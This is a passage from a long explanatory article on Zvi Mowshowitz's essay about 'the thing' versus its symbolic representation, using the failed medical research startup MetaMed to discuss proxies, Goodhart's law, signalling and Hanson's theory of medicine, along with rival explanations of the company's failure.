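# Zvi Mowshowitz's essay "The Thing and the Symbolic Representation of The Thing"

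## MetaMed and the origin of the essay, 2012 to 2015

*The Thing and the Symbolic Representation of The Thing* is a short essay by Zvi Mowshowitz about the difference between getting something and appearing to get it. The thing is the good a person would say they want, such as information that improves their health. The symbolic representation is whatever looks like the thing, or shows that one tried to get it, whether or not the thing is there. Mowshowitz argues that people often demand the symbolic representation even when the thing would be worth far more to them, and that sellers end up producing what people demand. Most of his evidence comes from MetaMed, a medical research company he co-founded and led as chief executive, which went out of business in 2015.

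Mowshowitz is an American writer who has also worked as a trader, a game designer and a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in probability, cognitive bias and the risks of AI. His blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, is now mainly about AI.

### The company

The idea for MetaMed came from Michael Vassar, who until early 2012 was president of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Vassar told VentureBeat that he had imagined Steve Jobs, then ill with pancreatic cancer, gathering Nobel laureates and physicians from around the world to work on his case, and that MetaMed was an attempt to offer that to others. In *Personalized Medicine For Real*, Sarah Constantin, who became the company's vice president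 of research, recalls different heroes, patients and relatives with scientific training who had found treatments themselves. One was the physicist Leo Szilard, who designed a course of radiation for his own bladder cancer. *MetaMed*, the post that introduced the company to readers of the rationalist discussion site LessWrong, gives a third story, about a woman who lost a fingertip. Her hospital told her nothing could be done, but she read the medical literature until she found someone whose experimental therapy let her grow it back.

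These stories are all about self-selected people who wanted the thing badly and had the money, training or stubbornness to go after it. The stories are good evidence that the medical literature sometimes holds answers that a patient's own doctors have missed, but rather poor evidence of how many ordinary patients would pay for a search.

Vassar formally started the company in August 2012 with Mowshowitz, Nevin Freeman and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who chaired the board. It launched publicly in March 2013. The Next Web's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed thinks you should have your own on-demand medical research* (2013) described a $500,000 funding round led by PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Most other accounts credit the whole sum to Thiel.

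MetaMed sold research reports, each on one patient's condition. The fullest description of the process is in Pogorelc's July 2013 article, *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians*. A client first talked to a case manager. MetaMed found a doctor for any client who didn't have one, collected the medical records, and agreed with the client on which questions to answer. Its team of doctors, researchers and statisticians then searched the published studies, checking them for funding bias (results that favor whoever paid for the study) and publication bias (journals' tendency to print positive results and leave out failures). Sometimes the team suggested a further genetic or blood test, and for a very complex patient it might design an experiment. About two weeks later, the client received a ten-page report to go through with a doctor. Vassar described the intended customers as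 people who had already spent tens of thousands of dollars on medical care and were disappointed with the result.

Reports of MetaMed's prices differ. Vassar told VentureBeat that it charged about $400 an hour for a doctor's time and $200 for a senior researcher's. The Next Web reported roughly $5,000 for 24 hours of research, which is close to what a senior researcher would cost at that rate, and both Pogorelc and the LessWrong post put the cheapest service at about $5,000. NHPR's public-radio item *A New Kind Of Second Opinion* (July 2013) gives an average cost of $3,000 to $5,000, which is hard to reconcile with a $5,000 minimum. It also mentions one bill of $250,000 and quotes New York Magazine's range of $5,000 to $250,000. *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Harper's, 2015) gives the highest figures, $25,000 for a literature review and a few hundred thousand dollars for a personalized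 study. A starting price near $5,000 has the most support. Insurance did not usually cover the service.

At $200 an hour, $5,000 bought about three working days. Much of that time would have gone into reading studies that the researchers then discarded, and a client looking at ten pages could not see that work.

At the launch, Vassar told VentureBeat that it seemed "very possible" to add 10 or 20 years of healthy life for a person who gathered all the relevant data. He also said he hoped to "humiliate" the American medical system into improving by building a product that worked better. MetaMed was seven months old and could not have had results to support the first claim, since the benefit would take decades to show. Sandor Gardos, a client and psychologist who had seen 80 experts about a serious condition without getting a diagnosis, said in the NHPR item that MetaMed was the only thing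 that had helped him. He was still ill, but he had a working diagnosis and a treatment. We can't judge how other clients fared from one who agreed to go on the radio beside a company vice president.

Vassar's ambitions also went beyond helping patients. In June 2013 he told a reporter for Harper's that the company could save many lives, but that what mattered was the signal it would send, "Hey! Reason works!" He added, "It's not really about medicine." Although Vassar emphasized the signal, his view is compatible with Mowshowitz's account that the company failed because its customers cared too much about appearances. MetaMed could demonstrate that reason works in medicine only if its patients actually got better.

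MetaMed had closed by April 2015, and the people who ran it have since given differing explanations. The essay's explanation is that most people who believed in the product did not buy it, and that many of those who did buy it judged the reports by how they looked.

### The essay

Mowshowitz wrote the essay after these events, probably in 2015, and published it on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. The same text is on the blog's Substack edition and on LessWrong. In Clearer Thinking's *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023), a December interview with the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, he called the essay the first post he wrote when he started the blog over and turned it towards the interests of the rationalist community.

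Mowshowitz deliberately left out of the essay the example that prompted it. He explains in a footnote that every time he tried to give details, he found himself accusing someone of fraud or, at a minimum, of completely missing the point. In the interview, he told Greenberg that the example came from venture capital. A founder can build a company, or can build something that will persuade investors in the next funding round that a company is being built, and the two require different work. An early investor who expects to profit from that next round has reason to back the founder who tells the better story, even if the investor doubts the story.

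MetaMed, which takes up most of the essay, is a stand-in for a case that Mowshowitz felt unable to describe. This affects how strong the essay's evidence is. Mowshowitz knew MetaMed firsthand and could report what clients told him. But he was also explaining why people had not wanted a product he sold, and he concedes in the essay that he is biased about whether it was any good.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and signalling

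Three ideas from economics and neighbouring fields help in judging the argument. The simplest is the proxy, something people measure or reward in place of what they want because it is easier to observe. A traveller in an unfamiliar town who picks the fullest restaurant is using the crowd as a proxy for good food. This is sensible, because looking through a window is quick and trying every restaurant in town would take a week.

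Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people are rewarded for improving it. Suppose the manager of a call centre notices that the best staff finish their calls quickly, and starts paying a bonus for short calls. Staff who cannot solve problems any faster can still get callers off the line sooner. Calls become shorter, but no more problems get solved, and perhaps fewer, and the manager can no longer use call length to judge who is good at the job.

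Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. In the early 1970s the Bank tried to steer the growth of the money supply through interest rates, relying on a relation between the two that had held in past data. The relation broke down soon after the Bank began using it. Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The better-known wording, about a measure that becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. In Goodhart's original case, the old pattern disappeared without anyone having to cheat, as banks and borrowers went about their business under new rules. Mowshowitz's essay also describes people doing their honest best, alongside others who look like frauds.

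Signalling means acting to show others, or oneself, a quality such as care or competence. Someone who drives three hours to a friend's birthday party, when a text message would have done, shows that the friendship matters. *Signalling need for care*, a paper on the uses of medical treatment, explains that biologists and economists developed signalling theory to work out when the receiver can trust a signal. A common answer is to trust signals that require a sacrifice. The drive is convincing because a person who did not care would have stayed at home.

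One act can be both a signal and a proxy, because the two terms describe different people's behaviour. The guest who makes the drive is signalling, and the host who judges the friendship by it is using a proxy. A symbolic representation, in Mowshowitz's sense, can be either. A buyer may use a handsome report as a proxy for good research, and may also use it to show a worried spouse that they are taking the illness seriously. The difference matters to a seller, because a buyer who was using a poor proxy might be glad to learn of a better one, while a buyer who wanted to reassure a spouse already has what they wanted.

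### Hanson's theory of medicine

Mowshowitz relies mainly on signalling, for which he credits Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson set out his theory in *Showing that you care* (2008), published in *Medical Hypotheses*. The paper begins with facts about medicine that look strange if people buy it only for their health. People are more willing to give their associates medical help than other kinds of help, and they want others to see them giving it. They like a family, a firm or a nation to provide care. Yet additional medical spending appears to improve health only slightly on average.

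Hanson then looks for a few assumptions that would explain as many of these puzzles as possible. He proposes an evolutionary explanation, in which our ancestors depended on allies but could not be sure who would stay loyal. Helping someone through an illness was a way to prove oneself a reliable ally, and people came to judge one another by it. On this view, modern medical habits descend from that situation. If a family pays for treatment partly to show that it cares, paying achieves much of that purpose in itself, and the family will not necessarily stop when further treatment no longer helps.

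Hanson called the paper an "ambitious theory paper" when he introduced it on his blog in *Showing That You Care*. He chose its assumptions because they fit facts he had already collected, so the fit is not an independent test of them. *Signalling need for care* presents a related theory that could explain some of the same facts, but in which the patient sends the signal. Illness is often hard to see and healthy people also like rest and attention, so submitting to treatment helps convince potential caregivers that the need is real. This would also explain why people accept treatments that do little for them, without assuming that anyone has to prove their loyalty.

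Hanson's argument relies heavily on the small value of extra medical care, and Mowshowitz also appealed to it when he spoke to Clearer Thinking. He cited a study in Oregon, where a lottery decided who could get subsidized health insurance, and said that winning had not substantially improved people's health. He exempted vaccines, antibiotics and the treatment of injuries, which he regards as plainly valuable. Greenberg objected that such a study measures only the effect of adding to the care people already get, and leaves open how much good the existing care does. Even if the extra care is useless, that does not establish why people buy it. A frightened patient who only wants to get well may pay for a useless treatment because nobody knows in advance that it is useless. To support Hanson, one would need cases in which people had good information about what would help and still preferred something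 else. Mowshowitz believes that MetaMed, a small company that failed, supplied such cases.

Mowshowitz also stretches Hanson's theory a little. Hanson's paper is mostly about what people do for their associates, but many of MetaMed's clients were patients buying a report about themselves, and it is less obvious whom they would have been trying to impress. Mowshowitz says people signal "to others and to themselves" that they are doing everything they can, which extends the theory to a patient who orders a report in private. The addition is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because signalling could then explain any purchase, however private.

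Hanson is the only outside theorist Mowshowitz names in the essay. He does not mention Goodhart's law. He also does not mention AI, although Vassar had come to MetaMed from an AI research institute and Constantin spent part of her time at the company trying to build software to diagnose patients.

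## How appearance displaced substance in the essay's account

MetaMed's founders assumed that people cared enough about their health to buy information that could save their lives. Mowshowitz first states this loosely, then narrows it to a claim he thinks the company tested. The narrower claim is that people who believe such information could become available will often pay a small fraction of what it is worth to them, given that belief.

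A research report can be worth buying even if it is unlikely to save the patient's life. To use invented figures, a patient who would pay $1 million to avoid dying, and who sees a one-in-twenty chance that the report will make the difference, should value it at about $50,000. MetaMed's starting price is roughly $5,000, a tenth of that.

Two other possible reasons for the company's failure fall outside the narrower claim. MetaMed may not have had the information, though Mowshowitz believes it did, and it failed to persuade most of the people it approached, most of whom turned it down quickly. But a number of people "well into the triple figures" told the company explicitly that they believed it had, or could get, information that might save their lives. Most of them bought nothing. Most of those who did buy chose a project far smaller than their problems justified, and haggled hard to make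 it smaller still. Mowshowitz concludes that events "conclusively falsified" the claim, although he admits that this was no randomized trial and that the sample was not large. A sceptic would first question whether the people who said they believed him really did, since he takes them at their word.

Mowshowitz explains the refusals by combining Hanson's theory that people use medicine to show they care with a point about blame. A patient who gets worse after following the doctor's advice has still behaved responsibly, but one who goes against it, even for good reasons, has to answer for everything that happens afterwards. Fear of lawsuits, which he thinks far exceeds the real danger, makes everyone involved even more reluctant to depart from standard treatment. If he is right, some patients may have avoided a report because they might learn something new from it and then have to choose between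 defying their doctor and ignoring advice they had paid for.

### What the buyers judged

Many of the people who did buy were unhappy with what they got. Mowshowitz says that customers judged a report by whether it looked like an expensive report should, and whether the work they could see seemed worth the money, rather than by whether the information would improve their health. The company took over a year and over forty cases to realize this. The visible work was mostly separate from the work that could make a client healthier.

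One customer with a very serious health problem showed the company what they had hoped to buy, a colourful, nicely formatted packet of information. The packet lacked what the customer needed to know, partly because it was completely out of date.

MetaMed changed in response. At first it spent almost all its time finding ways to improve people's health and developing a system for doing so without wasting money. Later it worked on making clients feel listened to, showing them doctors (ideally grey-haired and well-credentialed) who spoke with authority, and laying out its reports as beautifully as possible. This raised the price, and the company needed continued funding while it tried to sell at the higher price. To get it, MetaMed had to convince "the right people" that it could put on a proper show.

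Mowshowitz insists that the research never stopped, and that his colleagues begrudged every minute they spent on anything else. They wanted the polish to help get the research to customers. But customers who had haggled over a plain report now had to pay much more for a polished one, so the plan could work only if appearance was what they had found lacking. The extra sales did not come in time to save the company.

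### Wanting the symbol and misjudging the thing

Mowshowitz uses the phrase "symbolic representation" for situations with different causes. Near the end of the essay, he describes a vacation with his wife at a place that charged a lot for things he saw no value in. She enjoyed them greatly, he thinks because they meant "Vacation" to her. He has no complaint, since he was not the target customer. He adds that a person sometimes needs an expensive wine bottle, not an expensive wine. A host who buys a famous label to impress guests gets what they paid for, even if a cheaper wine would have tasted the same.

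A seriously ill person who buys a medical report presumably wants to get better, but may be unable to tell good research from bad. Economists call such products credence goods, which *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023) defines as products or services whose qualities consumers find hard to assess. The sellers are often experts who also advise customers on what to buy. *Contesting fake news* (2025) deals with an extreme version, in which customers cannot detect some attributes of a product even after using it. MetaMed's reports came close to that. Patients who followed a report and recovered might have recovered anyway, and those who stayed ill could not know whether better research would have found something, so patients had to judge the reports by what they could see.

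Appearance would be a fair guide to the quality of research if careful researchers found it easier than careless ones to produce a good-looking report. Econlib's *Geoffrey Miller* (2009), a blog post about the evolutionary psychologist's book *Spent*, illustrates the general point with college degrees. Employers can infer from a degree that someone is teachable only if unteachable people would struggle to get one. But any research firm can hire a designer, and a firm that skimps on research has more money left to pay for one.

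MetaMed was also let down by people it hired from outside the core team for important tasks that it could not fully specify. The tasks mostly did not get done. The hires did things that resembled the task, and kept billing or drawing their salaries until the company found out. Looking back, Mowshowitz could make sense of their decisions only as attempts to do what would pass for the job if nobody examined it closely.

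Mowshowitz gives no example of such a task. His footnote about the missing motivating example applies here too, since he admits there that he left out "a lot of details" that would have made the point easier to grasp. Readers have to imagine a case, such as a consultant hired to build relationships with hospitals who holds meetings and sends in a monthly summary without any hospital ever referring a patient.

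Goodhart's law applies to the reports and the contractors but not to the vacation. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes cases of the law as ones in which a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for that goal. In Hanoi in 1902, the colonial government (the regulator) wanted fewer rats (the goal) and paid residents (the agents) for each rat's tail they brought in (the proxy). Residents soon began breeding rats for their tails.

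For MetaMed's reports, the patient is the regulator, better health is the goal, the look of the report is the proxy, and research firms are the agents. A firm can win customers by improving its reports' layout without making anyone healthier, and as more firms do so, patients can learn less about the research from the layout. With the contractors, MetaMed was the regulator. It wanted a finished task but kept paying for signs of activity, so the contractors produced those instead.

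Mowshowitz's wife wanted the feeling of being on vacation and paid the resort for it. If the resort gets better at producing that feeling, she gets more of what she wanted. Goodhart's law doesn't apply here because there is no separate goal from which the proxy could diverge. It would apply if she had wanted rest and had chosen the resort by its brochure. Mowshowitz himself later told Clearer Thinking that status goods meet "legitimate human needs, in some sense", and the expensive wine bottle is surely a status good.

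The distinction makes the story of the packet harder to interpret. Mowshowitz presents the customer as someone who wanted the symbol, but he does not say whether the customer knew that the packet was out of date. If not, the customer may have taken good design for a sign of good research, and would have dropped the packet on learning the truth. The story would be much better evidence for Hanson's theory if the customer knew and still preferred the packet. The forty-odd reports are ambiguous in the same way, because patients who cannot judge research and patients who do not care about it will both complain about the formatting.

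The contractors raise a different problem, since MetaMed did want the work done. Braganza (2022) reports in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that economists usually advise employers to tie less pay to a bad measure of performance, and to pay a fixed wage if the measure is useless. But some of the people who let MetaMed down were already on salaries. A fixed wage removes the reward for inflating a particular number, but anyone who wants to keep the job still has a reason to look busy.

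### Selection without dishonesty

Mowshowitz says MetaMed's staff were never tempted to drop the research and sell only the polish. He thinks people capable of that would never have founded the company. But he also says such a process has a natural outcome after enough rounds of selection pressure: "Only the symbolic representation remains." Selection pressure here means that some sellers survive and others don't, whatever anyone intends. His claim is about what happens to a whole market over time, so one firm's good intentions don't contradict it.

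A made-up example, not from the essay, shows how this could happen. Ten firms sell medical reports, and each spends 100 hours on a report. The first spends 90 hours on research and 10 on presentation, the next spends 80 and 20, and so on down to a firm that does no research. Buyers look only at presentation. In each round, the five firms that spend the least time on presentation close, and five new firms open, each copying a different survivor. The average time spent on research starts at 45 hours, falls to 20 after one round, then to 8, then to 2, and reaches zero after four rounds.

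None of these firms cheats or changes its methods. A firm that insisted on 60 hours of research would close in the first round.

Now suppose buyers can recognize a really bad report, and reject any with less than 30 hours of research behind it. Five firms still close in each round, but firms whose reports buyers reject close first.

| | Average research hours if buyers judge only presentation | Average research hours if buyers also reject anything under 30 |
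|---|---|---|
| Start | 45 | 45 |
| After round 1 | 20 | 50 |
| After round 2 | 8 | 38 |
| After round 3 | 2 | 32 |
| After round 4 | 0 | 30 |

The average rises at first, because the emptiest firms close at once. Then it falls until every firm does exactly as much research as buyers can detect. Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist who studies proxies, similarly says in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that a real company with unusable products would not survive in a competitive market. He and his co-authors on the Hanoi paper therefore expect a proxy to drift from its goal only until something holds it back. Mowshowitz's "only" is too strong wherever buyers can spot the worst products.

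The closest published parallel to the first version of the illustration is about scientists. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories whose researchers never cheat. Laboratories that put more effort into rigour make fewer false discoveries but publish less. The laboratories that publish most are most likely to pass on their methods, with small random changes, to new laboratories. Effort fell from 75 to almost 1 on a scale from 1 to 100. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found the same collapse. In one set of runs, the share of false hypotheses that tested positive rose from 5% to 67%. They also found a coding error in the original that affected how often laboratories repeated one another's studies but did not change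 the conclusion.

Smaldino and McElreath also tested whether checking would help. They made half of all studies repeats of earlier work, and set the penalty for a failed repeat at 100 times what the original laboratory had gained by publishing. Effort fell more slowly but still fell to the minimum, because some careless laboratories always escaped detection. This makes the 30-hour floor look optimistic, since it holds in the illustration only because buyers catch every bad report, and patients reading about their own illness would miss many. An outside inspector might do better, although the one-expert, one-client model in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* does not support monitoring what experts disclose as a way to protect clients.

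The illustration is also too harsh because it gives each firm exactly 100 hours, so every hour of presentation takes away an hour of research. In general, a good-looking report may also be a good one, and a buyer needs to know how strongly they can favor looks before quality suffers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models this with the equation *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy between them. If *ξ* follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge discrepancies are more common than hugely good results, then *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the highest values of *M*. For medical reports, this would mean that a few firms can make their reports far more impressive than any firm can make them thorough. The most impressive reports would then tend to have less substance than slightly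 less impressive ones.

MetaMed tried to escape the trade-off by charging enough to afford both research and presentation. In terms of the illustration, a firm that wants 60 hours of research and 100 of presentation has to charge for 160 hours. A rival that does no research charges for 100 hours and produces a report that looks just as good, so the honest firm seems 60% more expensive for the same thing to a buyer who cannot judge the research.

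Devotion like the staff's might limit the slide towards pure appearance across a whole market. In Braganza's simulation, competitors care to some degree about the real goal as well as about winning, and the slide stops partway because those who drift too far towards the proxy get so little satisfaction from their work that they no longer try hard enough to survive. Fiercer competition makes the slide faster but does not change where it ends. However, this result depends on everyone in the market sharing the same concern for the goal, and MetaMed's contractors, as Mowshowitz describes them, had none.

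Mowshowitz offers little evidence that real markets have reached the end of this process. MetaMed's managers deliberately shifted towards presentation in response to customers and investors, so the change did not come from worse firms replacing better ones. Mowshowitz says that some of the products and services other companies offered MetaMed had gone through the process, while others had "skipped it entirely" because they were never real. Services that were never real are not evidence of selection, and he does not say how he could tell the two kinds apart. The argument is sound if firms differ, buyers reward appearance and new firms copy the survivors, but that leaves open how often all three conditions hold.

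### Vassar's speculation

Mowshowitz reports Michael Vassar's speculation that appearance has displaced substance in "giant sections of the economy". If Vassar is right, many goods and services, perhaps most, exist mainly to look like what their sellers say they are, and the real thing comes second or is missing. The blog post on Miller's book contains a similar line, "Many products are signals first and material objects second", but in that case the buyer still gets the object.

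Mowshowitz offers no figures to support Vassar's speculation. He says he finds examples all around him, but the one he describes is the vacation, where his wife got what she paid for. The speculation is most believable for services such as medical research or consulting, where a customer may never learn what the work was worth, and much less believable for ladders, whose buyers quickly find out how good they are.

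## Other explanations of MetaMed's failure, and Mowshowitz's later view

Mowshowitz sets aside the question of whether MetaMed's information was worth buying, and his critics begin with that question. If patients could get equally good advice elsewhere for less, they were sensible to turn down a $5,000 report, and their refusals do not show that people prefer appearances to health.

### Whether MetaMed had an edge

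Around New Year 2016, a LessWrong user offered MetaMed's failure as evidence that medicine is not about healing. A doctor who had written a guide to medical careers disagreed, arguing that medicine is mostly about healing and generally does it well, because people care too much about their health to give it up for appearances. The doctor argued that MetaMed failed because it could not do significantly better.

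The company had assumed that busy doctors miss a lot because they don't read the research. The doctor agreed that they don't, but said experts read it for them. NICE, the British body that decides which treatments the National Health Service will fund, has specialists review the evidence on each condition and publishes free guidance based on their reviews. Commercial services such as UpToDate sell similar summaries. MetaMed started years later, with fewer hours to spend and no panel of specialists for each disease. The doctor had read the sample reports on its website and thought they were significantly worse than NICE's guidance.

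MetaMed might still have improved on standard guidelines by tailoring its advice to individual patients. A guideline may recommend one drug to everybody when patients with a particular gene would do better on another. The doctor replied that the data needed to show this mostly do not exist. Constantin, who ran MetaMed's research, largely agrees. She now thinks that researchers rarely know enough about how genes affect treatment to improve on the usual choice, and that when they do, doctors often order the genetic test already. This is the best-supported point against the company, because an outside critic and the person with most reason to hope otherwise agree on it.

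Constantin also says that MetaMed never saw doctors give a patient an obviously wrong treatment, except when money trouble had forced the patient into substandard care. She believes the company was good at finding subtler problems, where doctors followed standard practice but studies favored something else. Her examples include higher doses of a common gout drug, brighter lamps for winter depression, and mirror therapy for phantom limb pain. So MetaMed's research was sometimes valuable, but neither the company nor the client could know beforehand whether it would find a better treatment. When it didn't, the client had paid thousands of dollars only to confirm what their doctor had said.

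The company's best-known success was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and a central figure in the rationalist community. His body clock ran slow, so his bedtime moved about three hours later every week. He had tried three mattresses, foil over the windows, red lights, and a low dose of the hormone melatonin an hour or two before bed. MetaMed suggested taking the melatonin five to seven hours before bed, while warning that the idea had little or no clinical backing. To his astonishment, it worked. Yudkowsky skimmed the long report and acted on its conclusion, which made him the kind of client Mowshowitz wishes MetaMed had found more often. He was also a friend of the founders, who took his case as a demonstration. His recovery shows that MetaMed could find an idea he had not come across, but one case is little evidence of how often it did.

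An openly hostile article on EncycloReader, a site that collects entries from online encyclopedias, attacks MetaMed's research standards. MetaMed's promotional page warned that unnecessary CT scans could expose children to radiation levels "up to those experienced by survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki". The study it cited reported only that some survivors had received doses as low as those from a scan. This was an embarrassing error for a company that sold careful reading of studies. The article also objects to MetaMed's claim that "as many as" 98,000 Americans die each year from hospital errors, but this complaint is weaker, since MetaMed's source did give that figure as the top of a range starting at 44,000. Both claims come from advertising, so they are only indirect evidence about the reports clients received.

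The LessWrong user who had brought up MetaMed replied to the doctor by citing the essay's story of the out-of-date packet. The user added that clients had not been telling the company they could get the same thing free, but had agreed that its help was worth, say, $100,000 to them and then offered $5,000. The user also conceded that anyone who preferred the free guidance would probably never have told MetaMed. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because the company heard mainly from people who had not found an alternative. The user thought that strong competition and customers' unwillingness to pay could both have made the company fail, and nothing in the exchange rules that out.

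### What Tallinn and Constantin blamed

Jaan Tallinn, MetaMed's chairman, said in 2015 that the company had not handled enough cases to learn from experience. MetaMed had planned to advise patients, see what helped, and use the results to advise the next patients better, but a few dozen clients with different illnesses were too few for that. EncycloReader gives his reasons as the difficulty of producing research results and limited interest from consumers. The two versions are compatible. Too few people bought reports, so the reports did not improve, which gave people less reason to buy them. On Tallinn's account, MetaMed may have been selling an early version of a product that needed hundreds of cases to become good, a possibility the essay does not discuss.

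Constantin puts more of the blame on the founders. She says they tried to solve too many problems at once, including advising healthy people on their habits, automating diagnosis, and getting incurable patients into trials of new treatments. She thinks they should have concentrated on rare diseases, where patients are highly motivated, genetic data matter, and a treatment found for one person can help others. That would have taken far more expertise in biology and medicine than the company had. She was also embarrassed to be an amateur and avoided approaching prominent scientists, but has since learned that they often work with amateurs.

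It is hard to know whether her plan would have saved the company. Perlara had more expertise and a narrower focus than MetaMed, but it still closed, just before she wrote her account. It had its own experimental research program and, in her judgment, got much further with the same dream.

According to EncycloReader, Constantin has also called the company's marketing poor, and thought the company could have been viable if it had avoided some fairly ordinary startup mistakes. If she was right, enough people were willing to pay for the reports, but MetaMed failed to reach or persuade them. This conflicts with Mowshowitz's statement that events had "conclusively falsified" the company's assumption about its customers. The doctor on LessWrong suspected that founders in general would rather blame the market than admit that their product was worse than the competition. Constantin's explanation is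 somewhat more credible because it is unflattering to her, though hindsight can also mislead people about their own mistakes.

### What the refusals can prove

Some people said they believed in MetaMed but bought nothing, and Mowshowitz takes them at their word. But telling a founder "I believe you" requires no commitment and is a polite way to end a sales pitch.

Someone can sincerely believe that a report might save their life and still be right not to buy it, because the chance may be too small. For the patient who would pay $1 million to avoid dying, a $5,000 report is worth buying only if it has a better than one-in-200 chance of saving their life. If they put the chance at one in 1,000, the report is worth only $1,000 to them. When MetaMed launched, a LessWrong reader described a friend with terrible fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain, who would have paid $5,000 for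 relief but not for a literature search of unknown benefit.

Clients who haggled may also have been short of money. A patient may value survival at $1 million without having $1 million, and Vassar expected his customers to have already spent tens of thousands of dollars on treatment. Haggling is weak evidence of indifference in any case, since people haggle over houses they badly want. Another participant in the 2016 discussion compared the clients to a reader who wants a good book but won't pay $5,000 for one.

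Mowshowitz offered one more explanation when he spoke to Clearer Thinking, though he was talking about himself. He avoids discussing his medical concerns with doctors because they would press him to do things he disagrees with. He would find it hard not to tell his wife what they said, and he would go through the stress even if he ignored the advice. This is close to the essay's point that patients who reject medical advice take the blame for the consequences. But a person who avoids doctors for this reason wants to be left alone, not to buy a symbol of good care, so a prettier report would not have won them over.

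MetaMed could have distinguished between some of these explanations by giving half its clients a plain report and the other half the same research in an attractive layout, then asking both groups how satisfied they were and whether they had followed the advice. It could also have varied the price. Mowshowitz describes no such test, and with a few dozen clients only a large difference would have shown up. He also doesn't report how clients' health changed, so we can't tell whether a client who complained about the formatting had overlooked excellent advice or had received little of use.

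MetaMed's closure is almost no evidence that nobody wanted its product, because most startups fail. Suppose 90% of them fail when people want the product and 99% fail when they don't. After seeing a startup fail, someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise the chance that nobody wanted the product from 50% to about 52%. The doctor had predicted MetaMed's failure but declined to take credit for the prediction for this reason.

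The refusals are still evidence against the founders' rough initial assumption that people who could get life-saving information would surely buy it. But they don't show what the people who refused wanted instead.

### The 2023 interview

By December 2023, when Clearer Thinking interviewed him, Mowshowitz had changed his mind about part of the story. He said that MetaMed had paid too little attention to the symbolic side of its work and too much to finding out what would help. He reasoned that patients who don't feel listened to don't follow the report's recommendations, so the advice doesn't help them.

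The essay accepts that MetaMed needed polish, but only to sell its research. According to the interview, some of the polish was also part of the treatment, because it made clients more likely to follow the advice. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose plain reports contain useful advice for 40 of every 100 clients, and a quarter of those 40 follow it, so ten get better. The company then moves some hours from research to talking with clients. Now only 30 of the 100 reports contain useful advice, but two-thirds of those clients follow it, so 20 get better. The company has done less research but improved more people's health, which was its goal.

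This weakens the essay's complaint that clients judged reports by the wrong features. Clients who wanted a doctor to listen and speak with confidence may have been asking for qualities that make advice easier to follow. The argument does not cover every kind of polish, though, because a report that merely looks expensive may please buyers without changing what they do.

Mowshowitz also regretted charging for the reports, for a different reason. Once MetaMed had revenue, investors judged it as a later-stage business and looked at the wrong things. If it had given the reports away, it could have shown investors rapid growth in users, and he thinks it would almost certainly have made the lost money back 10 to 100 times over. This is a bold guess, because if a report cost about as much to produce as its $5,000 starting price, 100 free ones would have used up all of the $500,000 the company announced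 at its launch, and MetaMed would have needed new investors quickly.

Free reports would have brought in the cases that Tallinn said the company lacked. They would also have removed the evidence the essay relies on, which is that customers' unwillingness to pay revealed what they wanted. The interview, however, describes asking customers to pay as one of the company's mistakes.

Mowshowitz's regret about charging connects MetaMed to venture capital, the example he had left out of the essay. Greenberg recalled an investor who would back only founders whose whole lives had led up to their company. Greenberg objected that hardly anyone's life works that way. The investor agreed, but still would not back founders who didn't tell their story like that. Mowshowitz thought this policy could be very profitable, because a founder who can convince one investor of an invented story can probably convince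 the next.

The investor in this example understands what the story is worth, so the example is clearer than MetaMed's case, where clients may have mistaken good design for good research. The policy stops being profitable when there is no next investor to persuade, and whoever owns the company then needs it to have a working product. Mowshowitz said that a founder has to build something useful first and produce impressive growth charts later, and that by the time MetaMed understood this, it could not change course.

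### The Oregon lottery

Mowshowitz still held in 2023 that much of American health care is symbolic, and his main evidence was the Oregon study. In 2008 Oregon had room for more people in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, and drew names by lottery from a waiting list of about 90,000. Because chance decided who could apply, researchers could compare winners with losers without worrying that healthier or more careful people had chosen to get insured. About two years later, they examined more than 12,000 people. Medicaid had produced no statistically significant improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar, but it had cut the rate of depression by roughly 30% and almost eliminated ruinous medical bills.

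Mowshowitz's summary, that people's health did not substantially improve, matches the physical measurements but omits the improvement in depression. The physical results were also too imprecise to rule out worthwhile benefits. The study could not settle whether insurance saves lives, but a later experiment was large enough to test this. The US tax authority sent letters about getting coverage to 3.9 million households, chosen at random from those that had paid a penalty for being uninsured. People who got letters were more likely to take out insurance, and the middle-aged among them were less likely to die over the next two years.

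Greenberg's objection, that extra care may do little while existing care does a great deal, would hold even if the Oregon results had been entirely negative. The doctor on LessWrong went further and argued that people who badly want to be healthy will keep buying care until it stops helping, so the last dollar they spend should bring only a tiny benefit. This is most convincing for insured patients, who pay only a small part of the cost and so have little reason to stop earlier. Hanson's theory predicts the same spending from people who want to show that they care, so the Oregon figures can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

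They may even help explain why people turned MetaMed down. A patient who had heard that more medical care often does little for physical health had reason to doubt that spending another $5,000 would help much, however well MetaMed presented its report.

### Approval and the simulacra levels

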